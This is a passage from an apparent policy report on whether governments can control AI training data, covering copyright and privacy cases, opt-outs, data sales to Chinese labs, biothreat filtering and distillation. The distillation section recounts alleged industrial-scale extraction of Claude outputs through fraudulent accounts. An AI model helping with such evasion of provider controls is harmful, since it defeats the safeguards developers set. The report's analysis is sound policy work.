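| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
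| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The smaller Comma model ranks first in its group because it does well on programming tests. Without those tests it ranks fifth of six, though only a point behind the leaders. The other models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at cleaning web text, so Comma's results don't show that licensed text is as good as the best unlicensed text now available.

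The same team tested that more directly in a smaller experiment, training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from different corpora. The model trained on Comma's text averaged 40.8 per cent and the one trained on FineWeb 43.7 per cent. They were level on school science and MMLU. Most of the gap came from tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a plausible ending for a description of an ordinary activity. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

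Alibaba's Qwen3 is far ahead of the other models in the table. It also trained on at least 18 times as much text as any of them, so we can't tell how much of its lead is due to licensing.

### Would binding opt-outs prevent capable models?

Opt-outs and crawler blocks probably leave most public text available for training, as long as owners have to act to refuse. If compliance removes 8 per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 13.8 trillion are left. Apertus is the best practical evidence, because its developers honoured opt-outs retroactively and still trained a model with 70 billion parameters. Nobody has trained an unrestricted copy of Apertus for comparison, so how compliance affects a model of that size is unknown.

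Applying these results to frontier models means extrapolating to much larger training runs. At six operations per parameter per token, the longest run by Fan and colleagues took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the larger Comma model about 8.4 × 10^22. The biggest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, over a thousand times more than either.

The gap could be wider for larger models. Fan and colleagues warn that larger models memorise more readily, and that theirs were too small to test mathematical reasoning. On four-option questions about *New York Times* articles, their models got 27 to 30 per cent right, little better than guessing, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 89.8 per cent without being shown the articles. Models that learn so little from a newspaper can't show what a large model would lose without it. But some of the gaps shrank with longer training. A frontier developer could probably cope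 with losing 8 per cent of its web text, perhaps with some damage in medicine and other specialised subjects, but no public experiment has tested this.

The answer changes if a rule treats rightsholders' silence as refusal. A developer limited to the cleaned Common Pile would have to train on it about 33 times to reach 15 trillion tokens, and 78 times to match the amount used for Qwen3. It could add purchased text, text from its own users and text generated by other models, and the supply of open text is growing (about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later). Still, the rule would seriously restrict any law-abiding developer that relies on public text. It is also closer to an opt-out rule than it looks, because platforms that refuse by default on their customers' behalf are gradually turning silence into refusal.

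According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers already disallow most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, because they have licensing agreements with the company. Binding opt-outs would strengthen publishers in licensing negotiations and make access to text depend more on money. The richest developers could pay for licenses, but a university would be more likely to go without the text. A developer outside the law's reach could keep using the archives.

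## Can copyright, privacy and content law stop training on public text?

Public availability does not make a text legal to use, because someone usually still owns the copyright. Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something original, and it lets the author decide who may copy the text. An author who puts a page online allows people to read it but keeps the right to refuse other kinds of copying. If the page describes a living person, privacy law may also restrict its use.

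Training involves a lot of copying. In a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the process in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Engineers copied a book from a digital library into the training set, cleaned the copy, turned it into tokens and copied the tokens many times during training. Such copying is generally illegal unless a specific exemption covers it, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. How far copyright restricts training therefore depends mainly on each country's exemptions and how judges interpret them.

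### American law

The main exemption in the United States is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. When judges assess the purpose, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

In the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. He also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent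 library out of pirated copies. The law firm Sher Tremonte points out in *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) that he did not decide whether downloading pirated books purely for training would be fair use, since Anthropic had kept them for other uses as well.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the money goes to the owners of about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 per work before fees. The settlement covers only past conduct and works on an agreed list. Owners of other books can still sue, as can anyone who objects to what Claude writes.

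Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about Meta's Llama models. Both judges sided with the developer on training, although PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) calls the rulings opposite. The judges disagreed about harm to the market. Chhabria thought a model could hurt authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copied none of their sentences. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

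The authors suing Meta lost because they had little evidence of such flooding. The US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, adds that Chhabria rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay for text would harm the public interest. Tobitt (2025), in *Publishers versus AI*, quotes his prediction that in similar cases with better evidence "the plaintiffs will often win". His ruling covers only thirteen authors, so it gives other developers little protection.

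The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. A contractor prepared about 25,000 training memos for ROSS using Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. The tool did much the same job as Westlaw, and ROSS could have worked from the court opinions, which are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote, as quoted by the National Law Review. They also held ROSS responsible for its contractor's copying, so a developer can't escape liability by buying its data from someone else.

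ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from existing opinions, and the judges noted that it could not generate original text, so they did not decide whether training a language model is fair. But they did count against ROSS the harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains why this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Chhabria had called such reasoning circular, because a developer owes a licence fee only if its use is unfair, so the lost fee can't itself make the use unfair. Baker Botts suggests that lost fees may matter only once a court has found the use not very transformative. If so, developers of general-purpose models are fairly safe from claims based on lost fees alone.

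The largest undecided case concerns text much closer to the open web. The *New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York over the use of their articles. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind the New York court.

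Market harm is again the main dispute. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes an internal message in which the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. OpenAI replies that its models rarely reproduce articles. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's own expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000. That figure doesn't address the publishers' stronger point, that a reader who gets a good summary may not visit the newspaper.

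### Exceptions in other countries

Other countries have exemptions that differ mainly in whether an author can refuse.

| Jurisdiction | May a company train on copyrighted text without a licence? | Can the owner opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unsettled; two trial judges allowed it for books | No opt-out rule in the statute |
| European Union | Probably, if it has lawful access | Yes |
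| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access | No |
| India | Yes, on a provisional ruling | Unsettled |
| China | No specific exemption | An official standard tells developers to obey robots.txt |

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online text, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine text for scientific research even if the owner objects. The AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including these opt-outs.

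European courts have not yet settled whether the mining exception covers language models. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, said on 3 November 2026 that in principle it does. His opinion does not bind the Court. Tobitt reports that a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI a year earlier because training ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics as well as extracting information from them. The two views are compatible if developers may analyse text but become liable when a model memorises it.

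An opt-out can also fail because of its form. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg held that a photo agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary language in its terms of use, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The previous section showed that written terms restrict far more text than robots.txt does, so similar rulings could greatly reduce the amount of text that European opt-outs protect.

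Japan and Singapore are much more permissive. Since 2019, Japanese law has allowed copying for data analysis, by companies as well as researchers, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself. Under official guidance from 2024, the exemption does not cover copying meant to make a model reproduce a particular work's creative expression. Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act allows copying for "computational data analysis" and overrides any contract that forbids it, including a website's terms of service.

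India has no copyright exception written for data mining, but a judge has provisionally found that an older exception probably covers training. ANI, a news agency, asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its reports while its lawsuit continues, and the court refused on 24 July 2026. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated storing articles for training as copying, but thought it probably fell under an exception for "private or personal use, including research". He read "private" as including a company's internal work, and "research" as including machine learning. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* notes that the copies must come from lawful sources, not from pirate libraries or paywalled sites entered without permission.

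China also restricts training text because of its content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Under a technical standard, they should sample each source and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the political system.

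China's rules do not cover models that a developer never offers to the public, and regulators mostly check models before release. The rules therefore control what Chinese chatbots tell the public more effectively than they control who trains a model. They also have not prevented companies from developing capable models. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens of text while the rules were in force.

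### Privacy law and public information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal information even if the person posted it publicly. A developer needs a legal basis for collecting it, and because asking everyone mentioned on the web for consent is impossible, developers rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their needs against the rights of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this basis can cover AI training under certain conditions. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. American state privacy laws are weaker on this point and often exempt public information.

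Italy came closest to using privacy law to stop a language model. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check, published more about how it used personal data for training, and given Europeans a form to object to that use. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain the model.

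In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, and a Rome court reportedly annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI may therefore pay nothing, and the case's lasting effects were a better privacy notice and a right to object.

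A government may struggle to enforce privacy law against a developer that doesn't need its market. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of face photographs from public websites to build a search engine for police. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it €90.5 million in total between 2022 and 2024 and told it to stop collecting or to delete their residents' data. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers there, and it is not publicly known to have paid any of these fines. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was considering action against Clearview's directors personally and that the company had not changed its behaviour.

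Clearview could not avoid American courts as easily. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In a later settlement it offered the people in the photographs a 23 per cent stake in the company, because it lacked the cash to pay them. But it still has its database and sells access to the police.

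### Proving what went into a model

To win a case about training, an owner generally has to show that the developer copied its work. Outsiders can't tell this by inspecting a model's weights. They can prompt the model to reproduce a text, but many works leave no recognisable trace, and a chatbot that searches the web may be quoting a page it has just fetched. In Delhi, ANI mistakenly relied on fourteen articles that had appeared after the models' training data ended, so training could not explain the similarities. Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini model on the articles of Like Company, the publisher in the European case. Tobitt reports that a US judge dismissed a claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they could not show that the use of thousands of their articles had caused them concrete injury.

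If a lawsuit survives that stage, American courts can order a developer to hand over evidence. This process is powerful but slow, and few individual authors could afford such litigation alone. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how OpenAI offered the news publishers a sample of 20 million chat logs, then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved their articles. Two judges ordered it to produce the whole sample. In *Bartz*, Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing what its training mixes contained but later took it back, and Judge Alsup held the gaps in the record against the company.

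Disclosure laws are meant to make some of this unnecessary. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. In it, developers must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether any were bought or licensed. The law sets no penalty of its own, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in court.

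The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary. The official template calls for large developers to name the top 10 per cent of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content taken. A large newspaper can learn from the summary that a developer used its site, but a blogger whose domain falls below the cut-off cannot. Neither law requires a list of individual works. Developers of existing models have until August 2027 to publish the European summary.

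Until such laws take full effect, a developer has good reason not to disclose its training data. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, in early 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* used this against the company. Meta's paper on Llama 2, a few months later, described the data only in general terms. Copyright suits may therefore have made training data harder for regulators to inspect, at least for now.

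### Training abroad

Copyright is territorial, so a country's law generally covers only copying that happens there. In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which had used millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying them but said it had done so outside the UK. Some of its staff worked in the UK, so Getty hoped to show that some of the copying had happened there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's poor records made this difficult, and its witnesses then testified that all the training had run on cloud servers abroad. Getty dropped the claim.

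Getty also argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, British copyright law could apply to some models trained abroad once someone brings them into the country.

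The Delhi court rejected OpenAI's argument that its training was beyond Indian jurisdiction because its servers were in the United States. The judge reasoned that the servers were only one part of a process that began with access to Indian articles and ended with answers to Indian users. Accepting OpenAI's argument, he wrote, would let infringers escape Indian law by moving that part abroad.

The preamble to the AI Act goes further and says that any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever it trains the model. Lawyers disagree about how far the binding articles support this. All these approaches depend on the developer or its model entering the country's market. Britain can do little under its copyright law about a foreign company that serves only foreign customers.

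### Damages, deletion and surviving copies

American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,000 works in the Anthropic settlement, damages could have ranged from $361.5 million to $72.3 billion, which helps explain why the company settled even after the court ruled for it on training. If OpenAI lost and the same minimum applied to each of 10.8 million news articles, it would owe $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because a court may count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

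Courts can also order a developer to delete data. Under its settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, but it may keep the models it trained.

Deleting a model is the strongest remedy, and American regulators have ordered it for smaller systems. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board says regulators can also order deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data, and the *New York Times* asked for deletion in its complaint against OpenAI. No court or regulator is publicly known to have imposed this remedy on the developer of a major language model.

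Such an order would force the developer to retrain the model on a different corpus. Training the Swiss model Apertus took six million GPU-hours, so repeating it would cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That could end a university's project, while a large company would lose some months of work and revenue. If the developer had already published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy.

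Withdrawn datasets also leave copies behind. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, was free to download until August 2023, when a Danish anti-piracy group had it removed from the site that hosted it. Anthropic had downloaded it in early 2021 and kept its copy, and people went on sharing others. The removal didn't change models already trained on the books, so it mainly affected newcomers who wanted to stay within the law.

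The withdrawal of LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images, worked somewhat better. Its publisher, the German non-profit LAION, took it down in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Stability AI had already trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the original. But the dataset contained only links, so old copies could not be used to retrieve images that their hosts had deleted. The cleaned version also gave developers a legal replacement, which nobody could offer for a library of pirated novels.

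### Companies that courts can reach

Unlike Clearview in Europe, Anthropic has offices, money and customers in the country whose courts judged it. It changed how it acquired books before the authors in *Bartz* sued in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it then spent many millions of dollars on printed books.

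The corpus became more expensive, but the training went ahead. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on staff writers, engineers and energy. A company that can raise billions can weigh the cost of complying with legal limits on text against the cost of the alternatives.

Many developers now pay publishers directly. David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers that sell licences, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had all signed such deals. He has an interest in presenting licences as normal, but the deals are real, and they give authors payment, which a ban on training would not. Licences can be expensive. ANI, a single news agency, offered OpenAI one for $7.5 million, according to Remfry & Sagar, which is almost three times the estimated cost of training Olmo 3.

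A legislature could go further and abolish the exemptions, so that every developer within its reach needed permission for every text. Developers elsewhere could still train on the same pages, which is the problem European regulators faced with Clearview. The US government, which has the most power over the leading developers, seems to want the opposite. In September 2026 the Justice Department intervened in the New York case to support OpenAI and Microsoft. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the department argued that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability.

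## Which training data can a government still control?

A government can't take back public text, but the leading developers now also train on practice tasks written by paid experts, licensed private archives and text generated by existing models. Much of this data has an identifiable holder who can refuse to share it, so a government has someone to regulate.

### When does public text run out?

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for quality and for how often a developer can repeat the same text. They expected the largest training runs to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this scarcity creates natural points of control.

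A rough calculation points to the earlier part of that range. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the training sets of frontier models double in size about every seven months. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025. At that rate of growth, a corpus that size would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2027 and exceed even the highest estimate of the stock by early 2028. But other models generated some of Qwen3's text, and the trend may not continue. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, already describes good public text as largely used up, though it gives no measurement.

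Running out of new public text means that the largest corpora stop growing. The existing text remains available, so a developer who needs only 15 trillion tokens can still train on it. The shortage may therefore give governments some control over the few largest developers, but it gives them almost none over anyone else.

Developers can turn to private text, but its owners can charge for access or refuse it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) cites an estimate that models have used less than 0.01 per cent of the world's data, although much of the rest is probably useless for teaching language. It also reports that OpenAI is paying the newspaper owner News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year.

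### Text that models write

Synthetic data complicates any plan to exploit the shortage. Hausenloy and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers could generate it covertly, with no crawler or seller for a regulator to watch, though they did not yet consider it a viable replacement for human text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still think it can't fully replace varied real-world data, especially for unusual cases and new subjects.

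Replacing even part of the training data with synthetic text shifts control from data suppliers towards the suppliers of chips and models. A developer needs chips to generate the text. If its own models are too weak to write useful text, it also needs access to a better one, and that model's owner can refuse. Synthetic data could therefore give the owners of frontier models more power over developers with weaker ones. They gain much less power if good models are free to download, because anyone can then run one privately.

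Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model that never learned how to make a weapon can't generate text that trains another model to make one, so limits on the first model's training data also limit its synthetic text. But this protection fails as soon as one capable developer not bound by the rules distributes synthetic text containing the missing knowledge.

### Data made to order

The clearest example of training data that is sold is the material companies commission for post-training. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a score. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives slide-making as an example. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint, hires consultants and designers to write a marking scheme, and sells both. The model's early slides are poor, but they improve as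 training rewards the better attempts. For programming tasks, vendors buy companies' private code, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes, and ask the model to find the fix itself.

Developers spend a lot on such environments. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a single year. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, reached annualized revenue of $2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

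American vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of a *Forbes* investigation, reports industry estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. It names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers.

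The $500 million figure is a rough estimate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) applies it to data labelling in general and gives no separate estimate for training environments. The published company figures account for less than a fifth of it. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese laboratories, and Mercor earned 2 per cent of its revenue from China, which would be about $40 million a year. Huxiu puts China's core budget for advanced post-training data at one to two billion yuan, or under $300 million, but that estimate probably covers a narrower category.

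### What American law already restricts

The United States already limits one kind of data sale through the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025. The program prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The department's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), lists six categories: genetic and related biological data, biometric data, precise location, health, finances, and certain personal identifiers. The rule also covers some sales to other countries, to prevent buyers there from passing the data on. The department's overview, *Data Security*, describes these measures as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the uses they are meant to prevent.

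The rule exempts public data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025) excludes anything lawfully available to the public in government records or "widely distributed media", including open repositories, so a Chinese company can download a web corpus full of people's names without breaking the rule. The definition also excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, even trade secrets, so it doesn't cover a copy of PowerPoint with a marking scheme.

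In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) proposes that the department fill this second gap with a new rule under the same emergency powers law. The rule would prohibit or restrict selling "covered AI development services" to listed developers. These services would range from experts' written reasoning to training environments, and officials would update the lists of services and developers as the technology changed. Datasets available to the general public would stay exempt.

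Dagher expects such a rule to be enforceable because a data vendor serves a handful of well-known customers, whereas a chatbot company serves millions of people. The vendors also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report an illegal sale, and whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties under existing law. He concedes that some data would still reach China, but points out that the government has kept its limits on chip exports despite smuggling.

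### Would a ban on sales work?

The best evidence for Dagher's proposal is how much Chinese buyers gain from American vendors' experience. A new environment often has bugs or rewards the wrong behaviour, and a developer can waste a lot of compute before discovering the problem. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because those products have already proved useful. It cites a study in which models' practice attempts took more than 70 per cent of the time in this kind of training. These attempts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips particularly lack.

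Sellers can also agree to withhold this data from other buyers. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay four or five times the normal price for an exclusive product. Even then, the vendor's staff remember what went wrong and can build a similar product faster for the next customer. A ban on finished datasets alone would not cover this knowledge, which is one reason to regulate services, as Dagher suggests.

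His legal argument has a weak point, though, because the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials" such as publications and films. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, the exemption doesn't cover a dataset that a seller makes to a buyer's specifications, because it did not exist when the two sides signed the agreement. But Forbes BiH reports that some of the sales to China are of ready-made datasets, which do exist at that point. The exemption is limited to expressive material, so the government could still argue that a simulated workplace is functional software and not expression. This would be harder to argue about a doctor's written explanation of a diagnosis.

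The market may also be less orderly than Dagher suggests. ChinaTalk counts dozens of vendors and says new ones appear constantly. Small firms have a strong incentive to sell a finished product to more customers, because each extra sale costs them almost nothing. AfterQuery reportedly gets half its revenue from Chinese business.

China could also replace the American vendors with its own. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, reportedly with Alibaba as lead investor. It puts the Chinese boom half a year to a year behind the American one. But Huxiu's later article describes quality problems in orders that pass through several subcontractors, with careful work in the first 5 per cent and padding in the rest. Buyers have begun testing each supplier's data separately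 and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't improve the model. A ban would probably hurt Chinese laboratories most in its first year or two and give Chinese vendors the customers they need to improve.

Stealing the data is even cheaper. On 30 March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, reportedly offering it for $1 million, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Mercor was then paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. It isn't publicly known how much of the stolen material was training data, but Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days.

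A ban on sales therefore looks useful for somewhat delaying Chinese models and raising their cost, but it probably would not stop a well-funded laboratory from training them. It would have no effect on pretraining.

### Hazardous biological data

Governments have a better chance of withholding important data in biology, because only a small part of biological data is dangerous. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed sorting biological data into levels modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, but tighter conditions would apply to data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect traits such as its ability to spread or evade immunity. Hausenloy and colleagues had earlier listed similar measures for dangerous datasets, including licences and background checks.

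Such controls work best on data from new experiments. A laboratory that has just measured how hundreds of mutations change a virus can put the results behind an identity check before anyone else has a copy. Virus genomes that have been in public databases for years are as hard to recall as web pages. The controls also need international agreement, because a measurement that one country restricts may be published openly in another country's journal.

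A developer can leave hazardous text out of its own corpus even if that text is already public. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. To filter the text, they flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then checked the flagged documents with a classifier. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute, and the models trained on filtered text did no worse on unrelated tests.

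The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, equal to about 0.05 per cent of the original training corpus. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, so filtering protects less if a model can search for documents.

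The result is encouraging for developers who want to publish a model that cannot teach people to make weapons. Filtering does not protect against a developer who wants the model to have the hazardous knowledge, because that developer would skip the filter. The test models were also small, and larger ones might reconstruct some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Post-training data can undo some of the benefit. ChinaTalk warns that training environments for biological tasks could improve a model's ability to help with gene synthesis or weapon design. A rule limited to those environments would be narrower than Dagher's and easier to justify, since it would apply to buyers in the United States as well as China.

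### Distillation

Another source of training data is the output of frontier models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. Distillation is much cheaper than building an environment where the student learns by trial and error.

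Companies routinely distil their own models, usually to make a smaller version that costs less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In testimony to a House committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this. He says they open fraudulent accounts and query the models on a massive scale.

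Anthropic made a similar accusation in the same month against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, alleging "industrial-scale distillation attacks", as the blog post *The AI Loophole* recounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the logs.

If the figures are right, they show why such activity is hard to stop. The average account made about 670 exchanges, no more than an enthusiastic customer might make in a few months. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That is tiny for pretraining but plenty for post-training, so a developer doesn't need to extract enough text to stand out in a company's overall traffic.

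The law gives the teacher model's owner little help. Jensen, in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, notes that American copyright generally requires a human author, which makes it hard to claim copyright in a model's answers. *Protecting Our Edge*, from the think tank CSIS, points instead to OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. Those terms are hard to enforce against someone who signed up under a false name in another country. American developers are also in an awkward position because they argue in court that copying other people's writing for training is fair use.

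Companies have therefore led the response. They can block accounts, limit what each customer receives, or alter answers to make them less useful for training. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* describes such measures but calls enforcement a serious challenge because extraction methods keep changing. Altering answers can also make the product worse for honest customers.

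The US government has mostly responded with hearings and proposals. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese model close to the American frontier. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Dagher reports that the White House then began considering a ban on businesses' use of Chinese models, while Congress expanded its investigations. Such a ban could reduce Moonshot's American revenue, but it would not undo Kimi K3's training.

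Even successful enforcement would affect Chinese developers unequally. The technology blog Interconnected argues that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good data, and that companies with their own data rely on distillation much less. Its claim that China has no full data industry looks dated after Huxiu's reports. But if the blog is right about why laboratories distil, those that can no longer buy data from American vendors would have more reason to distil American models. Dagher's proposed restriction on sales would therefore work better if American developers could also protect their models' outputs.

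Distillation has limits as a way to build frontier models. ChinaTalk describes it as a step before reinforcement learning, which produces a model's final abilities and the hardest improvements. But it admits that the evidence is mixed, since most of Mistral Large 4's gains came from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from training on examples. Some distillation also happens without an account, because people post chatbots' answers on the open web, where crawlers collect them.

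### Five mechanisms and the developer who refuses

Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five ways for governments to control training data. They present them mainly as ways to prevent models from gaining dangerous abilities, not to stop training in general.

| Mechanism | Who has to cooperate | Effect on a developer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Authors and developers | May expose the developer afterwards |
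| Mandatory filtering | Developers | None |
| Dataset reporting | Developers and vendors | Only vendors' reports remain |
| Dataset security | Whoever holds the data | Makes theft harder |
| Customer checks | Vendors | Blocks or delays purchases |

(The last column is an assessment of how each mechanism would work, not a test result.)

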